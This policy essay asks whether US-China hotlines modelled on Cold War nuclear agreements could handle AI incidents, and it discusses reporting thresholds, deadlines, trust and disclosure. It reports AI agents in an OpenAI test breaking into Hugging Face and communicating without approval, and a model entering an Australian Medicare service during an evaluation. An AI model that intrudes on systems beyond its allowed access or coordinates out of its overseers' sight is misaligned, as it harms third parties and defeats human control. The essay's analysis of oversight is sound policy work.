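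Suppose the United States and China had already signed an AI version of the 1971 agreement. Each would have to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained AI incident that could create a risk of war. The break-in was unauthorized, but hardly anyone would have expected an intrusion at an American company to lead to war, so the United States could have kept quiet without breaking the agreement.

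A lower threshold, such as serious harm in another country, would have made the question harder. An intruder on a platform like Hugging Face might be able to tamper with models that foreign users download, and investigators could need days to rule out tampering. Officials who waited for the findings could then conclude, as after a false alarm, that they had nothing left to report.

A closer Cold War parallel is the stray test missile, for which the two governments added a code in 1976. OpenAI was also running a test that went beyond its intended limits. After a stray missile, the sender had to consider whether the other side might misread the event. That is a better question for AI incidents than whether war might follow. By that standard, Washington probably still had no duty to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face incident, but it clearly would have had one if the agents had broken into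 a Chinese ministry.

An OpenAI model had entered a foreign government's system the month before. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, the model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australian officials who found such an intrusion without an explanation might have suspected a foreign intelligence service. A prompt message from OpenAI could have settled the matter because Australia is an American ally, but Chinese officials would have been much more likely to doubt such a message.

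During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had the records of its test and Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but the US government depended on one of them to notify it. Even OpenAI may have needed time to understand what was happening, because the agents had been communicating with one another without its approval.

The state deadlines would not have given a foreign government timely warning. Suppose a developer takes one day to recognize an incident and uses all the time the law allows, and officials take two more days to pass the report abroad. The foreign government would hear about it after 18 days under California's deadline and six under New York's, and AI agents can do a lot of damage even in six days.

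A prompt message would have been useful, though. A foreign government told of the break-in could have advised its own companies to stop downloading from the platform, change their passwords and look for signs of the same intruders. These precautions make sense whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, so the government could have given this advice without trusting the sender. In that respect the message would have been more useful than a nuclear notification, since a message about a stray missile would have been of little use without that trust.

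Trust would still matter if the recipient were deciding whether to retaliate. METR's investigation suggests a partial solution, which is to let an outside organization with access to the records check the developer's account. Nobody could do that for a Soviet missile commander. But METR published its findings weeks after the break-in, and Beijing might not trust an American evaluator's findings.

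### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons covered by their agreements, so each government controlled the information it had to report. With AI, a company has to tell its government about an incident before that government can notify another. If the company and the government each disclosed half of the incidents they could hide, only a quarter would reach the other country. If a domestic law got companies to report 90%, the share would rise to 45%. A treaty between governments can therefore achieve little without domestic reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency of incidents that threaten national security.

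Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit may make developers more careful, but a company that expects to be sued will want to disclose as little as possible. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection and the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among the main problems.

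American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviews thirty AI companies and finds that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, publish detailed information on novel risks. The group wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Its review covers only public reports, so the Chinese government may know more from private ones. But by Bessent's account, a Chinese model called Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, so an American company could have learned of a Chinese incident before the Chinese government did.

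AI incidents are much more frequent and varied than nuclear accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives examples ranging from explicit deepfakes to the accidental deletion of a company's code. It predicts more severe incidents based on normal accident theory, which Scott Sagan applied to the American warning system.

Frequent incidents would give the people running a channel regular practice, as encounters at sea did for the two navies. But dangerous encounters between ships resemble one another, so captains could learn a short set of rules for them. The governments would need a way to pick out the few AI incidents that deserve a message. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". This would exclude trivial incidents, but officials would still have to judge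 the scale, and could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* offers eight criteria to apply in sequence, which could help an analyst with time to think. In an emergency, a simpler rule would be safer because busy officials can overlook an agreement, as they seem to have done in 1979 and 1980. For instance, the two governments could agree to report every case in which a model under test gets into another organization's computers. Nobody would have to decide how dangerous the event was, though a developer that did not monitor its tests closely could still miss an incident.

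An honest report may also help a rival or a criminal, as a Soviet explanation of the 1983 satellite alarm might have done. A developer that explains how its agents broke into a system may reveal a security hole that others have not yet fixed and the abilities of an unreleased model. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries start with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. A first message could list the systems to check and confirm that the developer has stopped the agents, without describing how they broke in. That would be enough for a day or two, but defenders eventually need the method to close the hole.

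Missiles also have visible launch points and belong to few governments, whereas an AI agent can run on rented computers almost anywhere, and anyone can use an openly published model. Bessent said that some Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that people anywhere can import them without guardrails. If criminals used one of these models in an attack, Beijing might not know about the attack and so have nothing to report.

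Advance notice, probably the most useful part of the nuclear agreements, is hard to apply to AI. An AI test that goes as planned never leaves the developer's computers, so a foreign government sees nothing that a notice would explain. If the test goes wrong, the developer could hardly have said in advance which systems the agents would enter.

### Whether the two governments would use a channel

Elmgren and Koh are hopeful partly because both governments have become more worried about AI. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Concern grew in Washington after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's capabilities. Neither government benefits when criminals steal a model or a developer loses control of one. Both should find it easier to be honest about such events than about hacking by their own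 intelligence services, which the proposal leaves to other channels.

Some opponents of AI treaties also accept a crisis communication channel. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats such communication as harmless to American AI development but warns against letting the talks move toward enforceable limits. Like the old complaint that arms talks gave Moscow an advantage, this warning applies mainly to agreements that restrict what a country may build.

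The skeptics have strong evidence from earlier crises with China. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the hotline to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near Hainan Island in 2001. A separate phone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, argues that Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until top leaders have decided how to respond, "which may take days if not longer". Moscow used its hotline in the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, so the Soviet record is a poor guide to whether Beijing would answer.

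Elmgren and Koh hope to avoid the delay by sending messages to technical officials without first going through the political leadership. The nuclear centers can do this with routine messages, but an AI emergency would not be routine, and a Chinese official who answered without permission might be risking a career. A warning can still be useful without an answer. If Washington names the computers that may be at risk, Chinese engineers can check them while their leaders decide what to say.

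The bigger uncertainty is whether the sender would send a notice at all. Neither government has published a list of events it must report, so each seems free to decide that an incident is not worth mentioning. Washington and Moscow had similar freedom. They told each other about events that were hard to hide and are not known to have volunteered their false alarms. The Hugging Face break-in became public within weeks, so a notice about a similar incident would do little to prove that the channel works. A notice about an incident the sender could have kept secret would be better evidence.
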